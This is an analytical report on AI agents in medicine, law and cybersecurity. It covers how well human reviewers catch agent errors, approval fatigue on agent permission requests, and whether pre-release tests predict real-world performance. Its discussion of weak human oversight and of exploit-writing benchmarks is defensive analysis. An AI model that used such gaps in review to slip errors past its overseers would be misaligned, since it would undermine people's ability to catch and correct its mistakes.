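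In response, the curl project has handled reports of low or medium severity in public since 26 October, so that anyone can help assess a flaw or improve the fix. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that attackers can also read these reports and will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. Publishing a fix also encourages people with AI models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

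A patch protects nobody until organisations install it, and Verizon's median of 43 days suggests that much of the delay comes at this stage. Installing patches is also a better task to delegate to agents than writing them, because the maintainers have already approved the change. An agent could install an update on ten computers, check that they still work, then continue with the rest, restoring the previous version if something breaks. This could cut the delay from weeks to days without adding to the maintainers' work, though it wouldn't help with flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists.

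## Whether a professional's review catches an agent's errors

When a maintainer approves a patch, a doctor approves a prescription renewal or a lawyer signs a brief, the review protects people only if the reviewer notices any errors. Reviewers need enough time for each case and the skill to recognise a wrong answer. They also need information that didn't come from the agent, because otherwise they can only check whether its conclusion is consistent with its own account of the case. Errors have to occur often enough to keep reviewers attentive.

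Reviewers find it harder to stay alert as agents improve. If an agent errs in 10 percent of cases and an alert reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, 2 percent of cases still contain an error after review. If a better agent errs in 1 percent of cases and a bored reviewer catches only 30 percent of the errors, 0.7 percent do. Patients are safer with the second pair, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors. Experiments on automation bias can therefore show how much a reviewer adds, but not how safe the agent and reviewer are together.

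### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

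Graders who didn't know which advice a doctor had received gave the group with sound advice an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. A short course evidently doesn't make doctors reliable reviewers. But the difference is larger than the harm done by the flawed advice, because the comparison group received sound advice on every case and part of the gap comes from that help. Measuring that part would have required a third group working without AI.

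Experience gives some protection against accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
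|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They were specialists doing their usual work with the image in front of them, so a lack of skill or information can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. However, the researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time might soon lose its users' trust.

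*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to check, and that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't consistently help and can increase trust in a wrong one. A lawyer, who can open a cited case, is therefore better placed to catch an error than the doctor in phase one of Utah's pilot, who judged each renewal on what the agent had gathered.

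### Who should go first

One possible remedy is for doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they see the model's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare the two opinions and criticise both. The physicians averaged 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they saw the model's opinion after giving their own, and 85 percent when they saw it first. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

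The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's separate analysis in 48 percent of sampled cases when the model had already received them, compared with 3 percent when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the model record its answer before seeing the physician's.

The model alone scored 87 percent, which did not differ significantly from the scores of either group of physicians using it. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found that access to an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' scores, while the model alone did better than the physicians who used it. These results undermine the assumption that adding a doctor always makes the answer more accurate. They are much weaker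 evidence about live care, because a written case already contains the facts that somebody would have to get from a patient.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Someone who relies on AI for years may become less able to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which software marks suspicious spots while a doctor examines the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

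The study was observational and the patients in the two periods differed, so the software may not have caused the six-point fall. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but they did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which also affects how much they find. If the software did cause the fall, a drop that large in three months would be alarming.

A prospective Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used the software and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while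 they had the software. Afterwards, their rate was roughly the same as before they used it, after adjusting for differences between patients.

This is the better design, but it doesn't refute the Polish result, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Hospitals can reasonably have doctors do some examinations without AI and track their detection rates, which would protect the skill and show whether it is declining.

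### What law students let through

The trials in law mostly measured finished work, including any errors that the person using the AI failed to remove. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

A second trial, led by Daniel Schwarcz with Sam Manning, gave 127 law students six realistic assignments to do without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves real sources before it writes. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved the quality of four of the six assignments. The work done with o1-preview contained 11 instances of invented material, and the work done with Vincent AI contained 3. The researchers'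 summary, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, adds that people using Vincent AI produced roughly as many such instances as people using no AI.

The same kind of student checked the work in every condition, so the tool is the most likely reason for the difference. A firm may therefore prevent more fabricated citations by choosing a product that retrieves its sources than by telling its lawyers to be careful with one that doesn't. The counts are small, though, and a student in an experiment has less reason to check than a lawyer whom a court could sanction.

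Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota then studied how AI affects a lawyer's own reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. About 100 students summarised an unfamiliar area of law from five sources, and half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to do it. All of them then worked without AI to answer questions and write a memo applying the law to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini.

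The students who had used AI at the start wrote better summaries, understood the law no worse, and did better on the client's problem even without AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. When students used AI to revise their memos, many of the weaker memos improved but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students with stronger memos should have been better judges than the model of what to include, but under time pressure some accepted changes that weakened the memos.

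A trial lasting a few hours can't show how years of AI use affect lawyers. The results of short trials also conflict. Julian Nyarko of Stanford Law School cites a Cornell study in which students who used AI on one task did worse and gave up sooner on later ones (Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026)).

### Approval fatigue in security

Some of the clearest figures on how people respond to an agent's requests come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of its requests for permission. It also found that experienced users let the agent proceed without asking in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share among new users. However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

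People who approved 93 percent of requests may still have read them, because most of the requests could have been harmless. To test whether analysts are reading, a security team could mix in some requests that an analyst ought to refuse and count how many the analyst approves. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they watch. The planted requests also give reviewers more errors to catch, which should help keep them alert.

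Lack of time also limits review. An analyst who had to confirm an agent's verdict on 3,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten seconds for each. By contrast, reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment spent about 45 minutes on each of 110 software patches and rejected 46 of them.

### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, reverses the usual roles by having a language model check the clinician's decisions. Its tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinical officer types up the visit. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. The officer sees a green tick if the model has found no problem, a yellow bell if it has optional advice, and a red warning if it has serious concerns. The officer must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but may keep the original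 decision.

Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credited the tool when she detected signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda had randomly given the tool to half its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

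In the first month, clinicians who saw red warnings left almost as many of the problems uncorrected as colleagues whose warnings the system recorded but didn't display. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, and they began to act on more of the warnings. Penda also moved the checks earlier in the visit, because it was awkward for clinicians to take back a treatment they had already explained to the patient.

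A later trial was designed mainly to measure the effect on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but not to a statistically significant degree. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

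An expert panel also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was justified in only 284 cases. Unlike the doctors in Pakistan, who had trusted bad advice, these clinicians often failed to act on good advice. Penda's design has the advantage that a missed warning leaves patients no worse off than they would be without the tool, whereas a doctor who misses an agent's error lets through a mistake that the agent introduced.

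Another kind of warning might help doctors who review AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistan trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning would be less useful for errors that all the models share.

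### An interview by AI and a decision by a doctor

In Google's design, the conversational medical system AMIE interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It then sends a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft plan to a primary care doctor, who reviews them and decides what to tell the patient. This is level A2, with approval given at a time that suits the doctor.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement in which an AI system, AMIE, interviewed patients by text without advising them, then drafted proposals for a doctor to review. Across 60 scenarios with actors as patients, AMIE's interviews and proposals were better than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors working under the same restriction, and so were the final decisions after a doctor's review.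 The humans were at a disadvantage because they don't normally interview patients by text without being free to advise them. The trial compared whole arrangements, so the better final decisions might result more from AMIE's drafts than from the doctors' scrutiny.

Reviewing later removes the pressure of a waiting patient, but it doesn't give the doctor independent information. If AMIE never asks about black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut, the doctor may read a summary that looks complete and miss the bleed. The doctor would need both the ability and the time to question the patient directly.

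### Before, afterwards or by sample

The timing of a review determines what it can achieve.

| Review | What it can prevent | What it can only detect |
|---|---|---|
| Before each act | Any error the reviewer notices | Nothing, since the act has not happened |
| After each act | Further harm, if someone can still reverse the act | Harm that has already happened |
| Of a random sample afterwards | Repetition of a common error, once someone corrects the agent | Errors in the sampled cases, and roughly how common they are elsewhere |

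Suppose an agent handles 1,000 prescription renewals a week, ten of them are seriously wrong, and a doctor notices 70 percent of the errors in the cases they review. If the doctor reviews every renewal before it is issued, seven errors never reach a patient. If the doctor reviews them all the next day, they find the same seven, but some patients will already have taken the drug. A doctor who reviews a random 100 renewals finds at least one error in only about half of the weeks.

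This makes sampling look much worse than it is, because it assumes the doctor is equally thorough each time. Fifty hours of work allows three minutes for each of 1,000 renewals or half an hour for each of 100. In half an hour, a doctor can call the patient's usual clinic and ask for the latest kidney test, which might reveal an error that rereading the agent's summary would not. A careful sample is therefore a better way to learn how often the agent errs, though a full review better protects the patient whose renewal is wrong today.

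Most services should use both advance approval and later checks. A doctor could approve renewals of blood thinners in advance and check a sample of hay fever tablet renewals afterwards. Part of the sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious cases will miss the errors that nobody suspected.

### Where approval helps, and how to test it

The evidence for requiring a professional's approval is strongest for code repair, where careful reviewers found many bad patches. The case is also good for court filings, because a lawyer can check each citation against an independent source, although the sanctions cases show that some lawyers don't. For irreversible acts, such as wiping a computer, the argument rests less on any trial than on the size of the loss an analyst could prevent by questioning a rare, drastic step beforehand.

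A professional's approval is a much less convincing safeguard for long queues of similar decisions that are nearly always right, such as prescription renewals and alert triage, especially when the reviewer sees only what the agent has collected. Signing off on each case might do little more than cause delay and give the impression that someone has checked it.

A trial could test this on renewals of lower-risk drugs. Researchers would randomly assign requests to one of two arrangements with the same number of doctors' hours. In one, a doctor would briefly review every renewal before it went out. In the other, the agent would send renewals within set limits, and doctors would review risky cases beforehand and a random sample thoroughly afterwards. Independent clinicians with the patients' full records would then check every renewal in both groups within a day or two, early enough to correct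 most mistakes. The researchers could also include faulty requests from fictitious patients to measure how many the reviewers caught.

If serious errors reached 1 percent of patients under one arrangement and 0.5 percent under the other, about 4,700 renewals in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Utah's pilot had received about half that many requests in total by September, so the trial would need several states or a large health system.

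## Whether tests before release predict performance in use

Reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, so it matters how many the agent makes to begin with. Regulators and buyers usually judge this from tests. Regulators who approve a medical product assume that a product that passes its tests will also work on patients, and a law firm that buys a research tool because of its scores makes a similar assumption.

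Suppose an agent that renews prescriptions gets 98 percent of 500 test cases right. It could still do much worse in a clinic, for several reasons:

- Its language model saw the test cases, or close copies of them, in training, so the score partly measures memory.
- The test records were complete and tidy. Real ones contain gaps, scanned letters and old drug lists that nobody deleted.
- The test supplied every relevant fact, but a real patient doesn't mention the ibuprofen she takes for her knees because she doesn't think of it as a medicine.
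- The company changed the language model or its instructions after the test.
- The test ended with one decision, whereas in the clinic the agent also has to find the record, order a blood test and act on the result.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Participants imagined themselves in one of ten situations that doctors had written, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could ask GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

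| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People without a model chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and were better at naming a relevant condition.

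Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, often because people had left out facts. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out relevant information. People then failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model offered, about two-thirds of which were wrong. The models were also inconsistent: when two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

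Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20 percent of people using them got the matching scenario right. The simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people and had difficulty with different scenarios. This is a serious problem for current tests of medical agents, because most conversational tests use simulated patients.

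The study's main limits are that the participants weren't ill and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at drawing out missing facts, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people to find out.

### A triage result that changed with the answer format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52 percent of its responses to emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

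That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses to just four of the cases, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. The 52 percent is therefore evidence that the service handles gradually developing emergencies poorly, but it is a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

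The test also required the service to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original format, the models recommended too little urgency in 17 percent of responses. The figure was 50 percent when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21 percent when they kept the rewording but required a letter.

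All the free answers in that 50 percent advised same-day care, which the graders counted as less urgent than the emergency department. Many free answers across the whole test told the patient to check for a sign and go to hospital if they found it. A patient could have replied and received different advice, but the test ended after one message. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care every time they answered freely, but in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to choose a lettered option.

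These results make any single percentage from such a test hard to trust. But some of the errors that Ramaswamy and colleagues found would be dangerous in any format. ChatGPT Health sometimes noted that a patient's carbon dioxide was rising, a sign of failing breathing, and still advised waiting.

Averages can also hide higher error rates in the cases that matter most. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that three newer chatbots recommended too little urgency in 5 to 13 percent of answers to questions about breathing problems, and in 8 to 22 percent among high-risk cases.

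### Counting harm instead of wrong answers

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that grades how much harm bad medical advice could do. It uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors asked specialists. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, including the harm that could follow from leaving out a necessary one. Depending on the AI system, its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, which a check for false statements would miss.

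The researchers kept some cases private to guard against memorisation. They deliberately trained two models on the public cases, and both then scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern, but all of them did worse when the researchers made changes that shouldn't have affected the advice, such as adding irrelevant medical history. The researchers also typed cases by hand into some of the finished products, and the scores were lower than in automated tests. The two kinds of test took place on different dates, which may explain some of the difference, but a hospital should still test a product the way its staff will use it.

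A good score for an AI system also doesn't show how well doctors will perform when using it. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that AI help improved their plans, but the physicians often left out good suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone.

Tests can even rank the same kinds of product differently. In NOHARM, clinical tools that look up medical sources did better than general models. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a *Nature Medicine* study with the opposite result. On realistic healthcare conversations, GPT scored 88 percent and the clinical tool OpenEvidence scored 63 percent. A hospital that relied on only one of these tests could buy the wrong product.

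### Agents in simulated clinics

Other tests require an agent to do the work as well as give advice. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a simulated health record system with 100 tasks from real consultations. Each task required an average of 27 tool uses, for instance to find old blood tests, order a drug and write a note. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46 percent of the tasks on a typical attempt, 28 percent in all three attempts and about 57 percent in at least one. Success varied between attempts for more than a quarter of the tasks, so a hospital that tested the agent only once on each task would get a misleading picture of its reliability.

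The length and complexity of the tasks probably explain much of the difference from an earlier test, MedAgentBench, in which most tasks had a single step. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 70 percent of the MedAgentBench tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*.

In Fang, Li and colleagues' *KlinikeBench* (2026), agents had to question a simulated patient, order the right tests and make a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right in 90.7 percent of cases but met every requirement in only 29.4 percent, mostly because it skipped required steps. An agent fails a case if it never asks about a required topic, even if the patient brings it up, so many of the failures would not have harmed anyone.

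Fang and colleagues also compared diagnosis from a full set of intake notes with diagnosis through conversation. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower in conversation, while GPT-5.4's was 12.9 points higher. A buyer therefore can't estimate how an agent will do with patients by subtracting a fixed amount from its score on written cases.

The most recent of these tests, *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers online consultations. To pass, a system had to make sound decisions, communicate well and use tools correctly in the same consultation, and the best system passed 23.4 percent of the time. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that the leading agents passed 97 to 99 percent of simulated conversations on clinical safety, while the weakest failed about one in six. The two tests use different tasks and define a pass differently. A missing follow-up appointment,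 for example, can cause a whole consultation to fail in one test without affecting a safety score in another.

None of these scores measures how often agents make errors with real patients. Ardic found that the evidence on clinical agents still consists largely of technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective studies in routine care.

### Legal research tools

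In 2024, the companies behind the main legal databases advertised their AI research tools as avoiding hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024), a preregistered Stanford study, tested this claim independently. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, less often than GPT-4.

LexisNexis objected that it had promised only that the linked citations would be real, not that every answer would be right. Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had used Ask Practical Law AI, which it had not designed for researching court decisions, so the researchers added its Westlaw tool. The company also reported about 90 percent accuracy in its own tests, which it based on customers' usual questions. Some of the Stanford questions were harder because they contained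 false premises. Customers' usual questions are a fair measure of average use, but lawyers do sometimes start from a mistaken belief about the law, which is when they most need a tool that corrects them. The figures are for products from 2024 and are weak evidence about current versions.

Later results look much better. In October 2025, Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published a test with 200 legal research questions. ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, all scored higher than lawyers working without AI (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Their scores were within four points of one another (LawSites, 2025, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*). Lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study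 finds*).

The market leaders were missing from these results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its scores published. LexisNexis had withdrawn its product from an earlier Vals test, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to overstate how well the industry's products perform. Testers could prevent this by requiring vendors to agree to publication before the test.

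A legal agent also has to do more than answer single questions. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find legal authorities, confirm that they are valid and combine them into a complete answer. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which an agent receives the documents from a client's matter and must produce finished work. The work passes only if it meets every requirement. This rule makes sense when the only error is citing a decision that a higher court has overruled, but it is harsh when a lawyer could fix the error in a minute.

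Nobody can yet compare such scores with the rate of false citations in court filings, because that rate is unknown. Checking a random sample of filings could show the rate for each product if lawyers also disclosed which products they used.

### Planted flaws and live networks

In a security exercise such as the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers know where they put the flaws, and no opponent responds. On a live network, defenders block addresses and disable accounts, intruders change tactics, and a careless test can shut down a service people need.

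Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in tests, so a larger share of an agent's alarms are false. Suppose an agent detects 90 percent of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events. In a test with 50 intrusions among 100 events, almost all its alarms are correct. On a network with one intrusion among 10,000 events, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one, so about 99 percent of its alarms are false even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

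Memorisation is a particular concern because descriptions of old software flaws are public, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. To address the concern about memorisation, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. This is a good remedy, but testers have to keep finding new flaws. Even a perfect score doesn't mean that a model can attack any system, since Astra scored only 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests the same general skill.

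The best measurements of the gap between performance in tests and in use come from software development. Reviewers rejected many patches that had passed automatic checks, and curl's maintainers confirmed few of the vulnerabilities the scanner reported.

Evidence about networks is weaker because the university's IT staff let ARTEMIS do things they would normally have blocked. To measure the effect of defenders, researchers could run the same agent on two similar networks, with defenders responding as usual on only one. A defensive agent needs to be tested against human attackers who study its responses and adapt.

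### Where tests did predict results

Some test results do carry over to actual use. The finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge were tested on planted flaws and later found vulnerabilities in real software. In law, Magesh and Surani found fewer hallucinations in tools that retrieve real sources than in GPT-4. The later trial with law students had a similar result, with less invented material in work done with Vincent AI than in work done with o1-preview.

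AI Consult, the tool used in Kenyan clinics, gave mostly sound advice in live use, but clinicians often didn't follow it, and treatment failures didn't fall significantly. The model's medical knowledge carried over to the clinic, but whether patients benefited also depended on what clinicians did.

Tests before release seem most trustworthy when an agent's output can be checked directly, as with a software flaw or a citation. They are much less reliable when the result depends on how patients, clinicians or attackers respond. The IDx-DR trial avoided much of this problem by having ordinary clinic staff operate the software on real patients.

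### Shadow running, staged release and retesting

Shadow running, in which nobody acts on the agent's output, exposes an agent to messy records and unusual cases at little risk. It works well for an agent that isolates laptops, because the agent can log the machines it would have cut off for analysts to check. It is less suited to an agent that interviews patients, because the agent sees only the answers to questions that a clinician chose to ask. Reviewers should also examine some cases where the agent and clinician agreed, since both may have been wrong.

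Staged release can reveal how people respond to an agent. A company gives the agent to a small group first and expands only if serious errors stay below a limit it set in advance. The first group should resemble later users, because success with healthy volunteers is weak evidence about people with kidney disease. The company also has to be able to detect harm before the next stage. A slightly wrong dose can take months to cause symptoms, so a clinic would need to schedule blood tests instead of waiting for patients to report problems.

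Both remedies lose value when the product changes. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) kept the models and tasks the same and changed only the surrounding software, which supplies records, tracks progress and checks actions. The chance of completing a task within three attempts rose in 19 of 24 combinations of model and setting. A careless change could instead cause new errors. Companies should therefore retest after changing an agent's instructions or tools, even if the language model stays the same.

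A sensible retest would include every failure found in use and new cases that the developers haven't seen. Testers should run each case several times. Hospitals and law firms that buy agents should also insist on notice of updates and the right to keep the old version until they have tested the new one.

### What would show that a test is valid

Before release, a company could publish the rate of serious errors it expects, and independent reviewers could later measure the rate in a random sample of real cases. If the company predicted 1 percent and the reviewers found about the same, that would be good evidence that the company's test predicts performance in use. If the reviewers found 4 percent, they could look for the cause, such as patients leaving out facts.

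One product's test score could match its performance in use by luck, so researchers should also compare several products or versions to see whether those with better scores do better in use. Bean and colleagues made a similar comparison across scenarios. A scenario that was ten points easier for simulated patients was only two to three points easier for people when they chose a course of action, and there was no relationship when they named a condition. A valid test should also give similar results when testers change the wording or answer format without changing the problem.

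Utah could try this with Doctronic. Before the agent starts renewing a group of drugs without a doctor's prior approval, the company could run the current version on old renewal requests and publish the rate of serious errors it expects for that group. Independent clinicians with the patients' full records could then check whether the prediction was right.

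## How many errors are too many, and compared with what

None of the three fields has a single error rate that it accepts. The IDx-DR investigators set a passing mark that let the software miss up to 15 percent of patients with the disease. Courts penalise lawyers for a single invented case but accept document searches that miss 15 to 25 percent of the relevant documents. Aviation is far stricter about its worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The error rate people tolerate depends on the task, how severe a mistake would be, and the standard they measure the agent against.

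Error rates are also easy to misread. The four calculations below show what some typical rates mean in practice. They all assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no serious errors. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*.

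| Cases, all without an error | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In Utah's pilot, a group of drugs can move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions. Even if none of the 250 contained a serious error, the agent's true rate of serious errors could be as high as one in 83 renewals, or 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. One error among the 250 would raise that upper limit to 1.9 percent. Using the same method to show that an aircraft meets aviation's safety target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so engineers can't rely on testing alone.

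The rule also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70 percent, the bound for 250 cases rises to about 1.7 percent. Correlated errors can weaken the evidence much more. Suppose a company tests its agent on 100 scenarios, each in ten wordings, and the agent gets either all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. The 1,000 conversations then count as only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

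### Thirty citations and twenty steps

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with an error. If an agent invents 1 percent of its citations, the chance that all 30 citations in a brief are real is 0.99^30, or 74 percent, so 26 percent of such briefs contain at least one invented case. To keep that figure below 1 percent, the agent could invent no more than about one citation in 3,000.

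If the errors are correlated, fewer briefs contain them, but those briefs are worse. An agent might invent citations only when its connection to the case database fails, and then invent all thirty in the brief. It would still invent 1 percent of its citations overall, but only 1 percent of its briefs would contain any invented ones. A lawyer who spot-checks three citations per brief would catch every one of those briefs, but would miss about 90 percent of briefs with a single false citation.

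The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. If an agent takes twenty steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, all twenty succeed 82 percent of the time. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, this formula assumes that the agent is equally accurate at every step and never corrects a mistake. On those assumptions, a small improvement per step matters a great deal in long tasks. An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error, while one with 99.9 percent accuracy has an even chance of getting through 693.

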